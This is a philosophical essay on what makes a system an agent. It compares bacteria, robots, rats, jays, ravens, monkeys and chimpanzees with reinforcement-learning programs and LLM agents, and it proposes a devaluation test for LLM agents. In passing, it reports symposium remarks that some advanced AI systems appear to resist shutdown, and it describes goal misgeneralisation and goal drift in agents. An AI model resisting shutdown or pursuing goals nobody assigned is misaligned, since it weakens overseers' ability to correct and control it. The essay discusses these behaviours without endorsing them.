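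Evolution and upbringing are a bigger problem for the argument. A bacterium did not choose to seek sugar, and nobody chooses her native language or her earliest ideas of right and wrong. This is why Sebo warns against holding machines to stricter standards. If an outside origin disqualifies a machine's goals, it should disqualify ours too.

Defenders could reply that evolution doesn't assign anything, because it is not a designer and has no purposes. This is true, but I doubt it helps them, because agency would then depend on facts about the past that have no effect on how a system works now. Suppose biologists assembled a bacterium from chemicals to clean up oil spills. It would need food as much as any other bacterium. Jaeger, who expects artificial general intelligence to come from a laboratory like theirs, could hardly deny that the bacterium was an agent on the grounds that someone designed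 it.

A better reply is that a goal's history does not matter. Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, attribute this position to organisational accounts of life, which hold that an organism's concerns get their force from how it maintains itself now. Sugar is good for the bacterium because of what would happen to it today without sugar. On this reply, it is fair to treat people and machines differently, because people maintain themselves and current machines do not.

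However, if history does not matter, neither does the fact that designers assigned a machine's goals, so the reply also makes the first half of premise 3 irrelevant.

The first half of premise 3 may not be true of every AI system. Developers who use reinforcement learning specify a reward, and the system learns whatever tendencies earned it. Suppose a program gets a reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in training is green. It may learn to head for green things, a goal nobody assigned it, and keep doing so in a new maze where the exit is red. At the symposium, audience members raised the more worrying possibility that some advanced AI systems appear to resist being shut down. Some participants thought this might be a sign of emerging agency, while others replied that behaviour alone does not justify attributing desires to a machine.

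Jaeger answers that training still sets a system's objectives, though indirectly. This doesn't fit the maze program, whose designers wanted something else. A stronger answer is that a goal nobody assigned may still not be the system's own. Heading for green things does nothing to keep the program in existence, and nothing bad happens to it if it never finds any. This answer is consistent with the organisational view, but it no longer depends on whether designers set the goal, so the argument now rests almost entirely on premise 2.

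### Goals that do not serve survival

According to premise 2, a system's goals are its own only if they arise from self-maintenance. Yet people pursue many goals that do nothing for their survival, and some that harm it. Yin and Wu give the example of someone who accepts hunger to keep a promise. It would be strange to deny that keeping the promise is her own goal, and if anything it seems more her own than her wish to eat.

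Jaeger deals with such cases in a footnote. He says that organisms that sacrifice themselves usually do so to benefit offspring, relatives or other members of their species, which evolutionary theory can explain. He treats human suicide as an exception, and adds that overcoming the instinct to survive takes considerable effort. The evolutionary explanation may be correct, but it is about how the tendency to make sacrifices arose, and the best reply to Sebo's warning was that history does not matter. The effort that suicide requires shows that survival is a powerful goal, but not that all our other goals come from it.

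Barandiaran and Almendros have a better answer, which is that a person maintains an identity as well as a body. This identity is made up of habits that support one another and would fade if she stopped acting on them. She preserves it by acting, and it has norms of its own. A philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because being a philosopher is part of who she is. Keeping a promise can similarly preserve the sort of person someone is, even when it leaves her hungry. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a path of this kind from self-maintaining protocells, the simplest precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

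This makes premise 2 more believable, but also less clearly a reason to exclude machines. If a network of habits can have norms, a network of learned responses in a computer might have them too. Barandiaran and Almendros can deny this of present language models, because using a trained model leaves no trace in it, so its responses do not sustain themselves through use or fade with disuse. An LLM agent with a long-term memory does keep traces of what it has done, but a saved file stays on the disk whether or not the agent acts on it again, so it would not run down on its own as the definition requires. Both points depend on how engineers build AI systems today, which could change.

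### A robot that looks after itself

Imagine a robot that surveys a desert for a mining company. It moves into the sun when its battery is low. When a wheel bearing wears out, the robot drives to a store of spare parts and fits a new one.

The robot seems to meet the asymmetry condition, since it changes its own situation by moving into the light or replacing a part. Whether it meets the individuality condition is less certain. The battery powers the motors, the motors carry the solar panels into the sun, and the panels charge the battery, so each process would run down without the others. The robot and a bacterium both take in material from outside, but the bacterium turns sugar into parts of itself, while the robot fits parts made in a factory. Jaeger would say that the robot is not an agent because it does not manufacture itself. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that a system's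 adjustments help to maintain some of its own processes, and the robot may meet that definition, taken literally.

Whether it has norms of its own depends on how it works. Yin and Wu point out that labelling a variable "energy" does not give a machine a need for energy. They look for several further things:

- The variable helps to maintain the organisation that keeps the machine working.
- It affects what the machine does across several kinds of activity.
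- Disturbing it makes the machine vulnerable.
- The machine's own history can change how it responds.

If engineers programmed the robot to seek sunlight whenever its charge fell below 20 per cent, it would probably fail the last of these. A robot that once ran out of power in a sandstorm, and has kept a larger reserve ever since, might pass them all. Yin and Wu would then say that it has a *functional concern* with its energy supply, but would leave open whether it feels anything.

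The robot's existence may still be at stake even though the company could leave it switched off for a year and then start it again. Laboratories freeze bacteria and revive them later, and this doesn't make us doubt that bacteria have needs. It also doesn't seem to matter that the company built the robot for its own purposes. Sheepdogs need to eat even though farmers breed them to herd sheep.

The survey is the most awkward case for premise 2, because mapping the desert does nothing to maintain the robot. On a strict reading, the robot acts when it drives towards the sun but not when it drives back to work. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept this, because their definition makes a system an agent only "for a particular coupling" with its environment. But it is hard to believe that the robot stops acting when it turns round, since it uses the same sensors, wheels and route planning on both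 journeys and steers around the same rocks.

Turning round changes whose needs the journey serves. This suggests that self-maintenance explains why some outcomes matter to a system, which is separate from whether the system can act. Present AI systems seem to have no such stake in what they do, but they may still be able to act. To find out, we need to look at how they choose and control what they do.

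## Goal-directed action and habit in animals and learning machines

A hungry rat may press a lever in order to get food, or it may press out of simple habit. If food has followed the press often enough, the sight of the lever may set off the press by itself, and the food may play no part in the rat's choice. The two cases look the same from outside, but since 1981 psychologists have had an experiment that separates them, and reinforcement learning contains a very similar distinction. We can therefore compare how animals and machines control what they do, even if we can't agree on whether a machine's goals are its own.

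### Two criteria for goal-directed action

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these two conditions the *belief criterion* and the *desire criterion*. The definition goes back to 1994 work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. It resembles Davidson's pairing of belief and desire, but it comes with tests that an animal can pass without language.

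To meet the belief criterion, the animal must be sensitive to whether its action makes the outcome more likely. An experimenter can test this by giving the rat pellets just as often when it doesn't press the lever as when it does. Food will still sometimes follow a press, but pressing no longer makes food more likely, so a goal-directed rat should press less.

To meet the desire criterion, the animal must be sensitive to the outcome's current value. A habit depends instead on how much the action was rewarded in the past. Someone who has changed jobs and finds herself driving to her old office is acting out of habit, since she no longer wants to go there.

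### The devaluation experiment

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested the desire criterion by making a food unattractive after rats had learned to work for it. The procedure, now known as outcome devaluation, had three stages:

1. *Training.* Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. They also received the other kind for free, whatever they did.
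2. *Devaluation.* With the lever gone, the experimenters let the rats eat one kind of pellet and then made them ill, until they refused to eat it. One group came to dislike the pellet it had earned by pressing. The control group came to dislike the free one.
3. *Test.* The lever came back, but pressing it produced nothing.

The rats that disliked the pellet they had earned pressed the lever less than the control rats. Adams and Dickinson got this result in two versions of the experiment, one with the two foods on separate days and one with the foods alternating within each session.

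Illness alone cannot explain the difference, because the control rats had been ill too, and later tests confirmed that both groups' aversions were about equally strong. The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing now led to something disgusting. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. The rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this pellet and that this pellet was bad.

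Perhaps the lever merely reminded the rats of the pellet, and they avoided the lever in disgust without connecting the pellet to anything they did. This possibility is why the belief criterion is also needed. Experiments on how habits form provide some evidence against the reminder explanation.

### When an action becomes a habit

According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams went on to discover that devaluation reduces pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training, a result since repeated many times. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduces data from a later study in which animals had earned either 120 or 360 rewards before the test. Devaluation reduced early presses only in the group that had earned 120. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton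 (2021) describes how a rat with a habit keeps pressing for a pellet that it would reject if offered it.

The amount of training is only part of the explanation. The earliest devaluation experiments, in the 1970s and in 1980, all failed to reduce pressing. They all used an *interval schedule*, on which a press produces a pellet only if enough time has passed since the last one. Adams and Dickinson used a *ratio schedule*, on which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules directly, first matching the groups on how likely each press was to produce a pellet, and in another comparison on how often pellets arrived. Both times, only the rats on the ratio schedule pressed less after devaluation. This is hard to explain if the lever merely reminded rats of the pellet, because it should have reminded both groups.

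Perez and Dickinson explain the difference by how much a change in pressing changes the supply of food. If B is the number of presses per minute and Y the number of pellets per minute, then:

- On a ratio schedule, Y = nB, where n is the chance that a press pays.
- On an interval schedule, roughly, Y = B / (tB + a), where t is the average interval and a depends on the conditions of the experiment.

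Suppose n is one tenth, t is half a minute and a is 1. If a rat on the ratio schedule doubles its pressing from 20 to 40 times a minute, its food doubles from 2 to 4 pellets a minute. On the interval schedule, the same increase in pressing raises its food only from about 1.8 to 1.9 pellets a minute. Perez and Dickinson think animals learn what an action achieves from the correlation between the rates of action and reward over the recent past, which is weak on an interval schedule. Long training could weaken it further, because a practised rat presses at a steady rate and seldom finds out what happens when it stops.

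This explains the schedules well but does not account for every result. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone, on an interval schedule that left about half the tones without food. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when the food lost its value, although other procedures can produce a habit after about 360. When every tone brought at least one pellet, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to their actions once the reward becomes predictable. But when the cue was a lever sliding into the cage instead of a tone, habits formed even with unpredictable rewards, and Bouton does not claim to fully understand why.

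Long practice does not always produce a habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), rats' goal-directed control appeared to grow with training. Habits can also be reversed. Bouton reports that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can restore goal-directed control, so the rat had not forgotten what the lever did. A failed devaluation test is therefore evidence about one action in one situation, and the same animal may pass with a different action or in a different situation.

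### Which animals pass

Rats, monkeys and humans have passed the devaluation test, according to Perez and Dickinson. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* concludes that rodents, primates and some birds are sensitive both to whether an action produces its outcome and to the outcome's value.

There is much less evidence about other animals. In *Toxic but Drank*, 319 honeybees learned that an odour signalled fructose. When the experimenters paired the sugar with quinine or a toxin, the bees became less responsive to it. But extending the tongue at an odour does not produce the sugar, so the experiment cannot show whether bees know what their actions achieve. Dung considers it unclear how widespread goal-directed control is among animals, and this seems right.

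It is also risky to infer from a failed test that a species lacks goal-directed control. Rats seemed to lack it in the experiments published up to 1980 because of the reinforcement schedule used.

Even rats that pass seem to have a limited grasp of what they want, because they apparently have to consume a food to discover what it is worth to them. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats that had become ill once after drinking sugar solution kept pressing the lever for it until they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Similarly, rats that learn to work for sugar solution while hungry do not work harder for it when thirsty unless they have already drunk it while thirsty.

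Other researchers found that rats cut back on an action even without tasting the food again after the illness. Balleine and colleagues think the need for this extra taste depends on how close the action is to the food. They trained rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. After a single illness, the rats performed the second action less often straight away, but they cut back on the first only if they had tasted the solution again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that a simpler response to food-related cues controls the action nearest the food. If they are right, a drop in the last step of a sequence is weaker evidence of goal-directed control than a drop in an earlier one.

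### Model-free and model-based learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning draw a closely related distinction. A *model-free* system stores a value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value. A *model-based* system stores where each action leads and how much reward each state brings, and uses this information to calculate the value of an action when it has to choose.

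A hypothetical program starts in a small maze, where it can turn left into a room with grain or right into a room with sugar water. It earns no points for turning, 10 for eating the grain and 6 for drinking the sugar water.

In one common model-free method, *Q-learning*, Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking action a in state s. After each action, the program moves this value a fraction of the way towards closing the following error:

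> R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the new state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, but we set it to 1 here. The program first learns that eating grain is worth 10. Turning left earns no immediate reward, but it takes the program to a room where the best action is worth 10, so the value of turning left climbs towards 10. The value of turning right climbs towards 6, and the program settles on turning left.

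Now we make the grain worthless. We place the program directly in the grain room, skipping the turn, until it has learned that eating grain earns a reward of 0. Then we put it back at the start. We do the same with a model-based program.

| | Value of left before | Value of left after | Value of right, before and after | First choice after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-free program | 10 | 10 | 6 | Left |
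| Model-based program | 10 | 0 | 6 | Right |

The model-free program still turns left, because it changes the value of a turn only after making that turn. The model-based program works out that left leads to grain and that grain is now worth nothing, so it turns right at once. If the model-free program corrects a tenth of its error each time, the value of turning left falls to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9 over the next five trips, and the program prefers to turn right only after the fifth. Shea (2008), in *Concepts in Decision Making*, treats immediate sensitivity to devaluation as the signature of goal-directed control, whereas a system that relies on stored action values needs considerable experience of failure before it changes its choice.

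Model-free choice has the advantage of needing little computation. A program that compares every sequence of ten left or right turns must evaluate 1,024 sequences, while one that has stored the values only looks up two numbers. Habits may similarly help animals by leaving attention free for other things.

It is less certain that animal habits are model-free learning. *Habits without values* (2019) proposes instead that an action grows stronger simply because the animal has recently taken it, with no value stored. Devaluation tests cannot easily distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that a habit will continue when the reward loses its worth.

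Passing the test is not conclusive either, because a model-free program could also pass it. Suppose grain had often been worthless during training, and a red light had come on whenever it was. The program could store separate values for days with and without the light, and would turn right whenever the light was on. It would seem to work out the consequences of its choice, but it would only have learned what to do in red light. The test is informative only if the change in value is new to the system.

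### Butlin's argument from instrumental value

The woman who drives to her old office out of habit is still doing something, so goal-directed control is a demanding standard for agency, and we might want a lower one that includes habits. Butlin proposes a standard under which both programs in the maze are agents but systems that learn by *supervised learning* are not.

In supervised learning, the system receives an input with the correct output, and training moves its own output closer to the correct one. When AlexNet, an image classifier, labels a panda, the label has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system's actions affect the inputs it receives next. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. A move may earn no points but be the only way to reach a part of the game with many points.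 DQN can learn to make such moves because of what they lead to, which Butlin calls sensitivity to *instrumental value*.

His definition keeps Dretske's requirement that an agent learn to respond selectively to its inputs, and adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. Such learning uses information about how the agent's outputs change its later inputs, and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

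Under this definition, a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A robot that follows a programmed route through a maze is not an agent either, because it has not learned. But a program can be an agent without representing where its actions lead. For example, it could play a game many times, record the total reward that followed each move, and favour the moves with the highest averages. Butlin counts this program as an agent because the effects of its moves shaped what it learned.

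Butlin also thinks that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and that it remains one if engineers later switch off its learning. The alternative is that an untrained program choosing at random is already an agent because it could learn, and stops being one when its training ends.

Butlin's hardest case is a program trained by supervised learning to copy every move that a trained DQN would make. He says that DQN is an agent and the copy is not, because instrumental value shaped DQN's learning but affected the copy only through its training data. He accepts that whether something is an agent therefore depends on its history, and even denies that a perfect replica of a human that formed by chance in a swamp would immediately be an agent.

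This is a real difference in why the programs behave as they do, but I don't think it is enough to make only DQN an agent. Butlin cannot rely on the argument that DQN could find a better strategy if the game changed while the copy would need new examples, because he thinks DQN is still an agent after its learning has been switched off. At that point, the two programs do the same things and have the same abilities. It seems more reasonable to treat learning from consequences as good evidence of agency, and as the usual way for a machine to acquire it, than as something agency requires.

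### A language model trained on text and then on reward

In Butlin's view, a language model that has learned only from text is not an agent. During training, its predictions do not affect what it sees next, because the next word is already in the text. It therefore never learns to take advantage of the fact that its words become part of its input when people use it to write.

It is less clear whether a language model is an agent once it has been trained further with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT, an early example, was rewarded according to how well people thought it had responded to a prompt. Butlin mentions InstructGPT but does not say whether it is an agent, and under his definition the answer depends on what we count as an output.

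If the whole response counts as one output, training resembles the slot machines, because the model receives a prompt, responds, gets a score and moves on to an unrelated prompt. Butlin seems to favour this reading, since he treats a translation program's output as the whole sentence, even when the program compares several sentences before choosing one. If each word counts as an output instead, every word changes the input for the next, and the final score evaluates the whole sequence. The model would then meet the definition, although the environment it learned to influence would consist mostly of its own text.

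The answer is clearer when developers train a model inside a harness. Suppose the model has to repair a program and is rewarded only if the program then passes its tests. Opening a file earns no reward, but it shows the model what to change. A model that learns to open the file for this reason is sensitive to instrumental value, so Butlin should count it as an agent. A model trained only on text might open the same file because programmers in its training data did so, and that would not be enough to make it an agent. Most LLM agents have had both kinds of training, and it may be impossible to say how much each contributed to a particular action. Butlin's view that agency can grow gradually fits this mixed history quite well.

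A system could also become an agent without reward during training. Butlin points out that a model trained on dialogue could learn to predict how a person would respond to each thing it might say. If it could also judge which of the resulting conversations would be best, it could choose its words for their effects. This would be model-based control, and Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that some systems with such control act for reasons. An LLM agent may appear to act for reasons when it writes that deleting a file would break a program and then renames the file instead. But the written explanation may not have determined the choice. One way to test this is to change the value of the outcome and see whether the agent's choice changes.

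### A devaluation test for LLM agents

Suppose an LLM agent orders materials for a workshop with two tools. Tool K delivers copper wire and tool M delivers steel wire, but nothing in their names reveals this. A test modelled on the rat experiment could go as follows:

1. Developers train the agent by reinforcement learning, with a larger reward for copper than for steel. Some copies of the agent get a little training and others a great deal. Brass wire also arrives regularly, whatever the agent does.
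2. In a separate conversation that mentions neither tool, the agent learns that the workshop has no more use for copper. A control group learns this about brass instead.
3. The agent has to place an order without seeing what either tool delivers.

If the agent chooses actions by their outcomes, it should stop using K at once, while the control group continues. If heavy training has given it a habit, it may keep ordering with K even though it can correctly say that copper is useless and that K delivers copper. This would show that the agent had the relevant facts and did not use them.

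The agent should learn what the tools deliver through training, not from a record in its current input. With such a record, it could solve the problem by reading that K delivers copper and that copper is useless. This might still count as goal-directed control, but it would tell us little about whether training can create habits. The experimenters should also check that the agent can use M, since an agent might keep choosing K only because it can't use M. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goals.

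No known test of an LLM agent follows this whole design. *AgentHabit* (2026) uses "habit" differently, to mean a tendency that recurs across tasks, such as how thoroughly an agent checks its work. An agent could have such a habit and still check its work only when checking is useful.

*Technical Report* (2025) offers a closer parallel. It examines whether language model agents drift from their goals. The agents managed simulated stock portfolios and had to switch between goals such as making a profit and reducing emissions. At the end, they stated their goal. In the runs with only switching, agents whose stated goal had drifted almost always described a mixture of the two goals. Only GPT-4o mini, now an old model, ever named the competing goal alone. This suggests that an earlier goal can persist after it is replaced, somewhat as a habit does. But an agent's stated goal may differ from what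 controls its choices, a possibility the workshop test allows for.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes nearer to studying control itself. Its experiments rearrange a grid that an agent has to cross, while keeping the task equally difficult, and also give the agent several goals at once. They change the route to an outcome rather than its value, so they do not test devaluation. They also use probes, simple programs for reading information about the goal from the model's internal activity, before and after it reasons. In the workshop, a probe could be used to look for information about copper at the moment the agent chooses K. Finding none would be some evidence of a habit, though the probe might have missed information that was there.

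## Planning, self-monitoring and shared goals from lizards to humans

A rat that stops pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike is guiding its action by the result. Some animals may also be able to prepare for the next day or notice that they have forgotten something, and people can commit to doing things together. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello puts abilities like these in the order he thinks they appeared in human ancestors.

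### Tomasello's four forms of agency

Tomasello starts from the idea that evolution cannot equip an animal in advance for everything it might meet. Some animals therefore pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in their current situation, and check whether their behaviour is working. He models this as a feedback control system. Spinuzzi's (2023) summary of his book describes such a system as having a goal, a way of perceiving the situation, and a way of comparing the two to decide what to do.

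A thermostat has all three parts, so having them cannot be enough to make something an agent. Tomasello's animals also decide how to reach their goals, and their control systems form a hierarchy in which one system can regulate another. The later forms of agency extend this hierarchy:

| Form | Ancestors | Living stand-in | What it adds to control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Lizards | Acting towards a goal, checking the result, and holding back when the moment is wrong |
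| Intentional | Early mammals | Squirrels | A level that compares possible actions before the animal carries one out |
| Rational | Early apes | Chimpanzees | A further level that monitors and corrects the animal's own decisions |
| Socially normative | Early humans | Humans | Joint goals, by which partners regulate themselves and each other |

A lizard stalking an insect can strike or wait. A squirrel facing a gap between two branches can compare jumping across with going round by the trunk. A chimpanzee can realise that it has poor information for a choice and look again before choosing.

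Tomasello's "goal-directed" is a weaker term than Dickinson's. A lizard could have goal-directed agency in Tomasello's sense and still fail a devaluation test.

### Scrub jays that store food for the morning

Choosing between actions before carrying them out is a modest form of planning. But researchers usually use the word only when an animal acts for a future need that differs from its present one, Milius explains in Science News. A cat waiting at a mouse hole does not qualify, because it is already hunting.

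The best-known evidence comes from birds. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested eight western scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later. Yong (2008), in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*, describes the procedure:

1. Each jay lived in a cage with three rooms in a row. In the evenings it ate powdered pine nuts, which it could not store, and it then had no food overnight.
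2. In the morning, the experimenters shut it in one of the end rooms for two hours. One end room always had breakfast in it and the other never did. The jay spent three mornings in each.
3. One evening, the jay received whole pine nuts and could hide them in trays of sand in either end room.

The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast. They might simply have associated that room with hunger, so Raby and colleagues ran a second experiment in which both rooms provided breakfast, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays tended to store in each room the food it usually lacked.

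One associative explanation is that when a jay finds its own hidden food at a useful moment, it remembers hiding the food there and becomes more likely to do the same again. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* that this cannot explain Raby's results, because her jays had only one chance to store food in the experiment and so had never recovered any from those rooms. The explanation could, however, account for other experiments in which jays stored food several times.

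Sara Shettleworth, who studies animal cognition, proposed a different explanation that does fit Raby's results. Jays may just tend to put each food where they have seen less of it. Spreading food out protects it from thieves, and a bird with this tendency would not have to think about tomorrow.

Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which the two explanations make opposite predictions. Nine Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation, three times each. In one version, food was present every other day, so each compartment alternated between having food and having none. If a compartment had food on the first and third visits but not the second, a jay that expects the pattern to continue should store food there, because the compartment will be empty next time. A jay that evens out its supplies should store food elsewhere, because this compartment has had food more often than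 not.

The jays did neither, and spread their food about evenly over the three compartments. They did the same in the version with two kinds of food. These results support neither explanation, but they do not overturn Raby's result. The jays belonged to a different species, and to plan correctly they would have had to notice a pattern that took several days to repeat, which a person might well miss too.

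### Ravens that save tools and tokens

The evidence from jays is open to doubt partly because they store food in the wild and may have evolved special skills for that one job. Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), therefore tested ravens on two tasks they had not evolved to do, using tools and bartering. Wild ravens do not regularly use tools, and nobody has seen them barter.

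Five hand-raised ravens were tested, four in each task. In the tool task, a raven learned that a certain stone released food from a box. The next day it saw the box with food inside but had no stone. An hour later, in another place, the experimenters offered it a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the raven chose. The bartering task was similar, except that the raven learned to exchange a token for food with a person. A raven choosing at random would have picked the right object a quarter of the time.

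In the third and fourth experiments, the tray also held a small treat that the raven could eat at once, though the food it could get later was better.

| Experiment | Delay before use | Treat on the tray | Tool task | Bartering task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | Chose and used the stone in about 11 of 14 trials | Chose 143 of 144 tokens, exchanged 77.6% of them |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | Chose and used the stone in 88.8% of trials | Succeeded in 95.8% of trials |
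| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | Chose the stone in 73.8% of trials | Chose the token in 73.2% of trials |
| 4 | Very short | Yes | Chose and used the stone every time | Chose and used the token every time |

Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the ravens were planning, mainly because all of them chose the right object on their first trial, before they could have learned that saving it led to a reward. The ravens also chose it more often in the fourth experiment than in the third. If the stone had become attractive in itself, the delay should have made no difference.

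Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tried to reproduce the results with a program that cannot imagine the future. It stores two kinds of value. The first, v, is the value of doing something when a particular thing is in view, such as taking a token. The second, w, is the value of the thing itself. After each step, the program updates both:

> Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)
>
> Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

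Here u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, w′ is the value it has acquired through learning, and α is the speed of learning. Lind set α to 0.2 and the value of the good food to 6. Suppose a simulated raven gives a token to a person and gets the food. If the sight of the person asking for a token started with a value of 0, its value rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and to 2.16 after a second exchange. The token then starts to gain value too, because it leads to the person. The real ravens had 35 training exchanges, which would bring the token's value close to 6. Lind gave the small treat a value of 2, so the simulated raven takes the token instead of the treat.

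This undercuts the argument from first trials, because training had already made the token valuable. Lind also addresses the delay, arguing that when the ravens could use an object straight away, every correct choice led directly to food, which raised the stored values further. The fourth experiment was also the ravens' last, so they had had the most practice by then.

The 500 simulated subjects chose well at first, did worse when there was both a treat and a delay, and did almost perfectly at the end, as the ravens had. However, the program chose the stone less often than the ravens did. Lind found that a simpler program without the second equation failed completely, learning to take the treat instead. So the ravens need at least a kind of learning in which objects acquire value from what they lead to.

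Lind's program resembles the model-free program in the maze, so a devaluation test could show whether ravens do more than such programs do. Experimenters could make the food from the box unattractive while the stone is absent, then see whether the ravens still take the stone. Until someone does this, the raven results are good evidence of flexible, patient behaviour but much weaker evidence that ravens picture the future.

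### Monkeys that decline a memory test

In Tomasello's third form of agency, an animal monitors its own decisions. Psychologists call the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking *metacognition*. A student uses it when she skips an exam question because she can tell she doesn't know the answer.

Animals cannot report their doubts, so researchers give them a way to opt out. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested two male monkeys. Each trial went as follows:

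1. The monkey saw an image, which then disappeared for a while.
2. On two thirds of the trials, the monkey could then either accept a memory test or decline it. A correct answer earned a favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining earned a less attractive food for certain. On the other third, it had to take the test.
3. In the test, the monkey had to pick out the image it had seen.

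The key comparison is between the monkey's accuracy on tests it chose to take and its accuracy on tests it had to take. Suppose a monkey remembers the image well on half the trials and gets 90 per cent of those right, but gets only 50 per cent right on the other half. If it must take every test, it will score 70 per cent. If it declines tests at random, it will still score 70 per cent on the ones it accepts. It can reach 90 per cent only if it has some way to identify the trials on which its memory is poor.

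Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take. When he showed them no image to remember, they declined the great majority of the tests. They also declined more often after a longer wait.

This may not show that monkeys know what they remember. In a later review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Hampton himself lists several ways an animal could pass an opt-out test without examining its own mind. A bottlenosed dolphin, for example, had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, and could press a third paddle to escape to an easy trial. It escaped mostly when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz, but it may have done so only because it had learned that tones in that range seldom brought a reward. An animal might also escape because it notices that it is hesitating, or merely because no other response comes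 to it quickly.

The 2001 experiment avoids most of these problems. The monkeys saw new images every day, so they could not learn which ones to avoid. They chose whether to take the test before it appeared, so they had nothing to hesitate over yet, and accepting the test did not compete with answering it. Hampton tentatively concludes that the monkeys were probably monitoring their memories.

Others are less willing to accept it for opt-out tests in general. In another experiment, monkeys continued to avoid difficult trials without feedback after each one. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argued that simple reinforcement learning could explain even that. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, find that most researchers now disagree with him about primates and accept that great apes and some macaques, the group that includes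 rhesus monkeys, monitor some of their own thinking.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers suggests that a monkey with a weak memory might decline the test because it feels anxious or senses that the test is risky. It would then be uncertain without knowing that it was uncertain. Better controls may not rule out this possibility, and the opt-out test cannot show whether the monkey has any idea why it is declining. Carruthers's point is fair when applied to self-knowledge, but it matters less for agency, because a monkey whose anxiety reliably tracks the weakness of its memory is still using information about itself to decide what to do.

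Subias and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to testing for rational agency in the stricter sense, which includes revising one's beliefs. Chimpanzees and children chose between two boxes, one of which held a larger reward. The boxes then turned, and lenses in their windows made the rewards look bigger or smaller than before. When the new view contradicted their choice, the apes and the five-year-olds looked into the boxes from above before deciding, but the three-year-olds did not.

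### Joint commitment

The last of Tomasello's forms depends on *joint commitment*, which the philosopher Margaret Gilbert illustrates with two people out for a walk together. If one turns down a side road without saying anything, the other can fairly complain, which a stranger who just happened to be walking alongside could not.

Tomasello thinks that a joint goal creates a new kind of feedback control. When two people carry a table through a door, each compares what both are doing with what they agreed to do. Either can correct the other, and each can accept the correction as fair because they share the goal. He calls the result a "socially constituted feedback control system", in a passage quoted in Kling's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*.

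Much of the evidence comes from comparisons between chimpanzees and children. According to Kling, a chimpanzee that gets its reward before its partner does takes the food and leaves, whereas a young child keeps working until her partner has a reward too. In an experiment Tomasello published with Felix Warneken and Frances Chen in 2006, an adult suddenly stopped taking part in a shared task. Children under two and a half tried to get the adult to start again, for instance by pointing at the apparatus, but the chimpanzees never did.

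Tomasello finds a similar contrast in the wild. *Socially Normative Agency*, emptywheel's blog post on the book, summarises his account of how chimpanzees hunt monkeys. One chimpanzee starts the chase and others join in. If they catch the monkey, they all grab what they can, and those who did not hunt may eat as well as those who did.

There are several reasons to be careful with this contrast. Only three chimpanzees took part in the 2006 experiment, and their partner belonged to another species. Food is also a poor reward for testing commitment in chimpanzees, which compete fiercely for it, because one that runs off may be worried about losing its share. The hunting evidence is disputed. Christophe Boesch, who watched hunts in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, reported that hunters got more meat than latecomers. In 2021, Raphaela Heesen and colleagues found that chimpanzees and bonobos usually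 exchange looks or gestures before they stop grooming or playing together, somewhat as people do before leaving a conversation.

An ape that looks at its partner before leaving is not making a promise, and the look does not show that either ape would feel wronged without it. Children also protest when a partner breaks an agreement, and apes do not clearly do anything similar. The difference between children and apes is probably real, but it may be smaller than a comparison based on food suggests.

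### How well the stages fit

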